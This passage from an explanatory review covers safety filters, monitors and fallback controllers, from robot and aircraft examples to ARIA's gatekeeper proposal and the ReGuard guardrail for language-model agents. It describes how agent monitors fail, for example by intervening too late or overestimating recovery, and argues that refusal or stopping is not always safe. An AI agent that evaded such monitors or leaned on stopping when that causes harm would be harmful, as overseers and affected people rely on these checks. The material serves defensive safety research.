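The theorem compares the filter with the best safe policy, so it does not count the performance lost to an oversized family. If the designer includes weaker brakes than the vehicle has, the best policy that is safe under that family also stops too early, and the filter loses no performance relative to it. The other two sources of conservatism, a poor fallback and an early monitor, disappear only because a perfect filter has neither.

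Real filters are rarely perfect. Suppose the reward increases as the vehicle parks closer to the wall, but the monitor always requires 2 units of clearance. The task policy will never park closer than 2 units, however long it trains. A filter that errs in the other direction would let the vehicle crash. Learned filters can make both kinds of error, as the critic of Hsu and colleagues did even on a small race car.

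The theorem also requires the dynamics, rewards and filter to stay fixed. A filter that relaxes as data come in breaks this condition until the updates stop, and so does an opponent that keeps learning. The result applies only to the end of training and gives no bound on how long the policy takes to get there. It also assumes a convergence guarantee that deep reinforcement learning often lacks.

Oh and colleagues tested imperfect filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or leaving a walled area. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside the walls. Across five seeds, a filter that simulated the fallback until the car stopped prevented every violation during training. A filter that relied on a learned safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with CPO or an unfiltered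 learner.

The filtered policies matched the return of the unfiltered learner in the goal task. In the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter learned faster and reached a higher return than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from wasting experience on crashes. These tasks suit the method because the car can stop almost anywhere and so has an easy home set. In Goodall's tests, a simple linear controller had to balance the cart and pole constantly, which may explain why shielding reduced performance so much.

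### Training a policy to do without its filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) try to train a policy that no longer needs the filter after training. They use a control barrier function $h$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and limit how fast the robot may approach. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from an obstacle and may close at most half the distance per second. If the policy proposes driving towards the obstacle at 2 metres per second, the filter reduces this to 0.5 metres per second and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

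During training, the robot carries out the corrected action, but the policy receives a penalty for having needed the correction. The penalty has two parts,

$$\min(\nabla h \cdot v + \alpha h,\ 0) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1,$$

where $v$ is the proposed velocity, $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the corrected one, and $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are constants. The first part measures how far the proposal broke the rule. The second grows with the size of the correction but never exceeds 1 in magnitude, which keeps training stable. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the proposal in the example earns $-1.5$ from the first part and almost exactly $-1$ from the second.

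Yang and colleagues compared four ways of training a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Filter in use after training | No filter after training |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

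A policy trained with the filter but without the penalty came to depend on the filter. When Yang and colleagues removed it, this policy did worse than one trained without a filter. The penalty prevented most of this dependence, but even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it. At least where a failure would be serious, CBF-RL is therefore better suited to reducing a filter's interventions than to replacing the filter.

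Yang and colleagues also trained a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in this way. Without a filter, it avoided obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high on which a policy without the safety training stumbled. They argue that noisy measurements make filters difficult to use on such robots. They give no failure rates for the hardware tests.

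### The touchdown game

Competition is a hard test for a cautious robot because an opponent can exploit hesitation. *Turning Safety into Competence* examines a game in which two Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2-metre field and each tries to be the first to cross the other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends.

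The method, called S2C, first trains a safety filter against an adversary and then trains the task policies with the filter in place. Its theorem extends the permissive-filter result to two players. If the filters are perfect and both players are restricted to safe policies, any equilibrium of the filtered game (a pair of policies where neither player can gain by deviating) is also an equilibrium of the original game. Because of the restriction to safe policies, the theorem does not cover a reckless opponent.

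S2C won 76.5% of games in the first version and 77.5% in the second. The next table shows the win rates of four other training methods, with and without the same filter added only after training.

| Training method | First version | First version, filter added | Second version | Second version, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
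| PPO-Lag | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |

In the first version, the late filter made every method safer but changed the win rates little. In the second, it reduced the win rates of the three strongest alternatives by 10 to 22 percentage points. It also did not improve the safety of the method that ends each episode at a violation, where 69.1% of games were free of violations, compared with 69.7% without the filter. The paper's explanation is that these policies had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it blocked.

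S2C was also harder to exploit. In the first version, its most successful opponent beat it by a margin (wins minus losses) of 11% of their games. For the other methods, this margin was between 54% and 75%. The opponents came from a fixed pool of trained policies, including reckless ones. No one trained a new opponent specifically to beat S2C, so the 11% margin is only a lower limit on how exploitable it is.

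The game's rules also favour the method, since a robot that violates safety loses the game immediately. A filter that prevents falls and collisions therefore helps the robot win. In a task where risky behaviour usually earns more reward and failures are rare, the same filter might reduce the reward even after joint training.

Finally, a real robot played against a person in ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. S2C scored in seven attacks and defended successfully in seven trials, and it avoided violations in eight attacks and nine defences. The best alternative scored in five attacks and defended successfully in six trials. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance, although the person reached higher average peak speeds against S2C than against any other policy.

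## Where fallback policies are used

Aerospace engineers call a safety filter a run-time assurance system. Hobbs and colleagues say it is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems, and they list uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control and spacecraft. The task policy can also be a person, such as the fighter pilot in their opening example.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

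In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over the Arizona desert while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told the pilot to pull up, and his instructor radioed him from another aircraft to recover, but he could not respond. As the instructor called for the third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, which it would have hit in about three seconds had the dive continued. F-16s had carried the system since autumn 2014.

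Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up when a collision is imminent. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, and a system that interrupted every steep dive would stop them from doing their job. The pull-up therefore has to start late, but still early enough to avoid the ground.

A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose the aircraft dives at speed $v$ and at an angle $\theta$ below the horizontal. It needs a time $\tau$ to roll level and then follows a circular arc upwards with acceleration $a$. If its speed stays constant, the height it loses before it flies level is

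$$h = v\,\tau \sin\theta + \frac{v^2}{a}\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

An aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 173 metres during a one-second roll and another 500 metres during a pull-up at 40 metres per second squared, for a total of 673 metres. If a heavy load reduces the acceleration to 30 metres per second squared, the total rises to 840 metres. A designer who had to allow for both loads would start the recovery at 840 metres, just as the monitor in the wall example had to assume weak brakes.

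Auto GCAS is a hand-designed fallback in regular service. Its manoeuvre is a fixed sequence rather than a policy that an algorithm optimised against a family of models. Differences between aircraft can change when the manoeuvre begins, but not its steps.

### Why certified practice favours simple fallbacks

Hobbs and colleagues count verification and certification among the largest barriers to autonomous control in passenger aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if its probability is at most $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or about one failure in a billion hours. Flight tests alone cannot demonstrate such a rate, because by the rule of three, a 95% confidence bound would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

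Engineers therefore have to argue from the design as well, and a simple design makes the argument shorter. The pull-up in the formula above depends on four numbers, and a reviewer can calculate its result for any combination. The networks that Hsu and colleagues trained for a small race car contain tens of thousands of parameters, and no reviewer could say what any one of them is for. A fallback also has no mission to complete, so engineers can leave out most of what makes a task policy complicated.

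ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes how to bound the behaviour of a function that is too complex for conventional assurance, using a monitor that can hand control to a recovery function. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general.

A simple fallback can usually recover from fewer states than a complex one, so the monitor has to interrupt the task policy sooner. Black-box Simplex checks each recovery plan in advance instead of trusting the fallback, which would in principle allow a neural network to serve as the fallback. A certification authority would still have to be convinced that the model behind the check is accurate and that the check always finishes in time. Doing this for a diving aircraft would probably gain little, because a good recovery manoeuvre is already known. A learned fallback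 has more to offer a stumbling four-legged robot, which has no equally obvious manoeuvre.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to design the switching logic in a run-time assurance system. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) do this for a given backup controller in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. Two of the seven researchers, including Hobbs, were at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The team considers existing designs too conservative and looks for a rule that uses the untrusted controller as much as possible while keeping the system safe. Their experiments used simulated aircraft. This approach keeps a conventional fallback, but a badly learned rule could still switch to it too late, so the rule needs its own safety argument.

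### Assisting a racing driver

A racing driver, unlike an unconscious pilot, objects to losing control. Fast drivers also spend most of a lap near the edge of the safe set, where a filter would tend to intervene. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) presents a filter designed for this situation and tested with people in Assetto Corsa, a realistic car-racing simulator.

The filter uses a safety value that a neural network learned by driving in the simulator, without access to the simulator's equations. While a person drives, the filter corrects their commands gradually, whereas a conventional filter would take over abruptly at the last moment. The same kind of correction rule later kept a simulated quadruped walking.

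The study's 83 participants drove in one of three groups: without assistance, with a conventional safety filter or with the new filter. Compared with unassisted driving, the new filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing drivers' comfort or sense of control. Compared with the conventional filter, it improved satisfaction, comfort and the sense of control while remaining robust. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, and answers about satisfaction and control are subjective. Even so, the study measured how the filter affected the people using it, which experiments on robots such as quadrupeds leave out.

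The safety value and the fallback were both learned here in a single simulator rather than against a model family, and training did not treat the other cars as adversaries. The safety value therefore does not account for a rival who deliberately forces the driver off the track, or for a real car whose tyres behave differently from the simulated ones.

### Isolating the fallback from the network

A fallback that runs on the same computer as the task policy can fail along with it. If the neural network's software freezes the machine, or an intruder takes over its operating system, the monitor may be unable to act. The inductive argument for safety filters depends on the monitor and the fallback continuing to run.

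*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a program called a hypervisor divides one computer into separate virtual machines. One runs Linux and the neural network. The other runs a small real-time operating system with the monitor and the fallback, and only it can read the sensors or drive the motor. The network receives measurements and returns proposed commands through a narrow channel. If the hypervisor detects abnormal behaviour in a virtual machine, it can shut that machine down and restore a trusted copy.

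Nesti and colleagues first tested their design on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that has to stay upright at the end of a rotating arm. The task policy was a neural network with 769 parameters, which they trained in simulation using an evolutionary algorithm with 250 generations of 50 candidates each. They acknowledge that balancing a pendulum does not require a neural network, but they chose the pendulum because it moves fast enough to test the design's timing.

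The fallback is a linear controller, and the monitor uses a single number to decide whether it could still recover the pendulum,

$$I = x^\top P x,$$

where $x$ lists how far the two angles and their speeds are from the upright balance and $P$ is a fixed matrix of weights. States with $I < 1$ form an ellipsoid, and an optimisation chose $P$ to make this ellipsoid as large as possible within the region from which the linear controller succeeds. The fallback takes over when $I$ reaches 1 and returns control only when $I$ has dropped below 0.1. Because $I$ grows with the square of the deviation, the pendulum has to come back to about a third of the limiting deviation, which prevents chattering.

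Computing this number took at most 0.4 microseconds. The full loop from the sensors through the network and back took up to 3,976 microseconds, and the controller needs a new command every 4,000 microseconds. The monitor also checks whether each command is fresh, so the fallback acts if Linux misses a deadline.

The monitor departs from the inductive argument by testing the current state rather than the state that the network's next command would produce. In principle, one bad command could therefore carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. The shortcut could be dangerous on a system with a smaller margin between the two regions.

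Engineers designed this fallback by hand for one nominal model rather than computing it for a family of models. Nesti and colleagues later tested it on a small family by varying the model's parameters by 5%. They simulated recoveries from points on the edge of the ellipsoid and none failed, but they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. On the real pendulum, they show the fallback taking over after a push but do not give a failure rate over repeated pushes.

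The second test system was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor with obstacles, using a camera and a laser scanner. It is hard to write equations that include every hazard in a corridor, so the monitor used a safety envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. Both systems ran on real hardware in a laboratory, as did the gameplay filters on four-legged robots. Those filters used learned fallbacks trained against an adversary. The two lines of work complement each other because a network trained against the worst disturbance still needs a processor that nothing else can block.

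### ARIA's checked backup controller

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of speculative research, proposed using fallbacks in controlling advanced AI. Its programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), centres on a "gatekeeper", which is unrelated to the switching algorithm of the same name. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe there. An autonomous system could then run only with a machine-checked proof that the probability of breaking the specification stays below a limit.

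Proving this in advance may be too hard for a large network, so version 1.1 of the thesis also covers verification during operation. In a footnote, it adopts the black-box Simplex scheme. Before every action, a verifier must certify that a backup controller would still be very likely to return the system to a safe region afterwards. If the verifier cannot certify this, the backup controller takes over.

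The backup's only purpose in this proposal is to be verifiably safe, but it need not be a simple controller. Elsewhere, Dalrymple says the programme's modelling language should be able to express a decision module that switches between two neural networks. The guarantee is also weaker than the worst-case one because it is qualified by "very likely". The harder problem is building an accurate model. Physics provides good equations for a pendulum, but supply chains and clinical trials, which the thesis lists as possible applications, involve people who may respond to the system in ways the model doesn't include.

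ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which covered the checked backup controller, and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The initial applications are now in cybersecurity. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0 of the thesis, May 2026) attributes these changes to AI progressing faster than expected and to timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow becoming less likely.

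The new thesis keeps the three-part design as a possibility for later, with "a main controller, runtime monitor, and backup controller" whose combined behaviour would carry a certificate. It also keeps run-time monitoring as an additional safeguard, to detect when observations no longer fit the mathematical model. The checked backup was one of a few candidate methods for making powerful AI systems certifiable in the 2024 version, but in the 2026 version it is an example of what engineers might build for energy or transport once the tools are ready. Neither version reports an experiment with it.

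### A learned fallback for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions, such as clicking buttons on a website. Developers commonly protect such agents with guardrails that classify each output as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. *From Refusal to Recovery*, which Pandya, Bland and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, argues that these guardrails are only half of a safety filter because they have a monitor but no fallback.

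The guardrail ReGuard learns both to detect coming failures and to replace the actions that would lead to them. It is a small language model, Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, that reads a text description of the situation and assigns a safety value to each possible next piece of text. Its training uses a discounted recursion for the worst safety margin, a method Fisac and colleagues introduced for robots. Failure depends on what happens in the simulated world, such as a collision or an overdrawn budget, not on the wording of the output. When the value of an agent's proposed action indicates a coming failure, ReGuard writes a different action. It doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so the same guardrail can protect different agents.

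In the first test domain, the agent steers a car among obstacles towards a goal. It reads distances and angles as text, and chooses between left, right and straight on. The car's speed is fixed, so it cannot brake. The table shows the results when each guardrail's recovery policy steered the car throughout.

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
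| Single-step training, labels from the policy above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Single-step training, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the policy that was given the exact state, which shows that a usable fallback can be learned from text. The comparison with general-purpose models is weaker evidence because those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest ran with almost no time to reason.

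ReGuard's monitor has the more serious weakness. It correctly identified 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but only 56% of those from which the fallback would fail. It therefore overestimates what the fallback can do, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. Simulating the recovery before each action, as model predictive shielding does, would be a natural check, but it needs a simulator of the agent's surroundings at run time.

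In another experiment, Pandya and colleagues tested guardrails on three language models of increasing size that drove the car. One alternative paired LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier that they retrained for driving, with the second recovery policy in the table. That policy steers better than ReGuard when it is always in control, yet the combination hardly improved the success rate. LlamaGuard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it handed over control when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard's monitor and fallback were trained together, and the monitor intervened early enough for the fallback to act. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three driving models.

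### A shopping cart that is already lost

In the second domain, the agent must bring an online shopping cart below a budget of \$50 before checkout and can remove only five items. One test started with seven items that cost \$469.89 in total. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters removed five of them, but the total was still \$118.98. The next table lists each of the model's choices and the lowest total still possible after it.

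| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | \$469.89 | \$31.46 |
| \$68.50 | \$401.39 | \$31.46 |
| \$23.95 | \$377.44 | \$31.46 |
| \$14.47 | \$362.97 | \$50.99 |
| \$34.00 | \$328.97 | \$118.98 |
| \$209.99 | \$118.98 | \$118.98 |

The third removal lost the game by 99 cents, although it lowered the total like the others and two removals remained. A classifier that judged this action alone would not flag it. The cart had not yet failed but could no longer avoid failing, like the vehicle that has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop.

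ReGuard removed a suitable set of items and finished at \$40.94. It succeeded on seven of eight different starting carts, while the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on five. GPT-4o also succeeded on seven without special training, but eight carts are too few to rank the methods. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a large model may already be able to recover in tasks that are well represented in public web data.

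In the third domain, ReGuard can only give advice. A second language model plays a human driver, and ReGuard writes a sentence when the driver's intended action looks dangerous. This raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. A robust evaluation over both kinds of driver would use only the second result, which is the lower one. ReGuard only had to find persuasive words, because its prompt already contained the correct steering direction.

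All three domains are simulations, and the fallback was not computed against a family of models. The recursion averages over what the agent may observe next instead of taking the worst case. The training did not include web pages written to mislead the agent, which would be the obvious adversary. Pandya and colleagues name two other limitations: the method needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and each guardrail covers one fixed safety rule.

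### When stopping does harm

The vehicle in front of the wall has an easy home set because it can park. Guardrails that refuse to act rely on refusal being safe in the same way, which is reasonable for a chatbot asked for dangerous instructions but can be misleading for a car. In the driving test, LlamaGuard alone had the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm. On a road, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would keep moving after its controller refused to act.

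The same assumption can enter through the definition of harm. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of a specification that compares two versions of events, one with the AI in control and one in which it does nothing:

$$\Pr\big(\text{someone is harmed with the AI in control, but not if it does nothing}\big) < 10^{-4}.$$

Ammann's version also mentions specifications that compare the harm from the AI with the harm from doing nothing. This keeps designers from blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but the result depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts with a parked car, doing nothing hurts no one, so every later crash counts against the AI. But if it starts when the car is already heading for a pedestrian, doing nothing also ends in a crash, so an AI that doesn't steer away meets the specification. If a system takes over partway through, its designer has to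 compare it with the best available fallback or count all harm.

Many digital tasks are like the moving car. Suppose an agent moves a hospital's appointment system to a new server, and the rules allow at most 10 minutes without service. The agent can safely stop at any time before it switches off the old server. After that, every minute of inaction counts toward the 10-minute limit. The fallback is to restart the old server, which normally takes 6 minutes, so it has to begin within 4 minutes of the switch-off. If a restart can take as long as 9 minutes, the fallback has to begin within 1 minute. The home set here is the set of states in which one of the two servers is running, so the system is outside it if the agent freezes halfway through the move.

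An irreversible action permanently changes the recoverable set. If the agent erases the old server's disk, the fallback no longer exists, and the system is safe only if the new server already works. The owner may want the disk erased after a successful move, so the action isn't always forbidden. But the monitor has to check beforehand that the new server works under every model in the family, since no later observation can help. Sending an email or publishing a password leaves even fewer options for recovery, because there may be no state to return to.

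Designers can sometimes create a home set where the task does not provide one. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour before sending them, so that the fallback has time to cancel them. A file system could keep deleted files for a month. These measures slow the task and help only if the monitor detects the mistake before the hour or month is over.

Stopping is not a safe fallback for every task. An agent that trades shares and stops with a large holding remains exposed to the price. Selling everything at once would end the exposure but may cause the loss the rule was meant to prevent. The only true home set is owning no shares, and a fallback has to reach it gradually while the price keeps moving. The monitor therefore has to limit the size of the holding from the start, based on how fast the fallback could sell it in a bad market.
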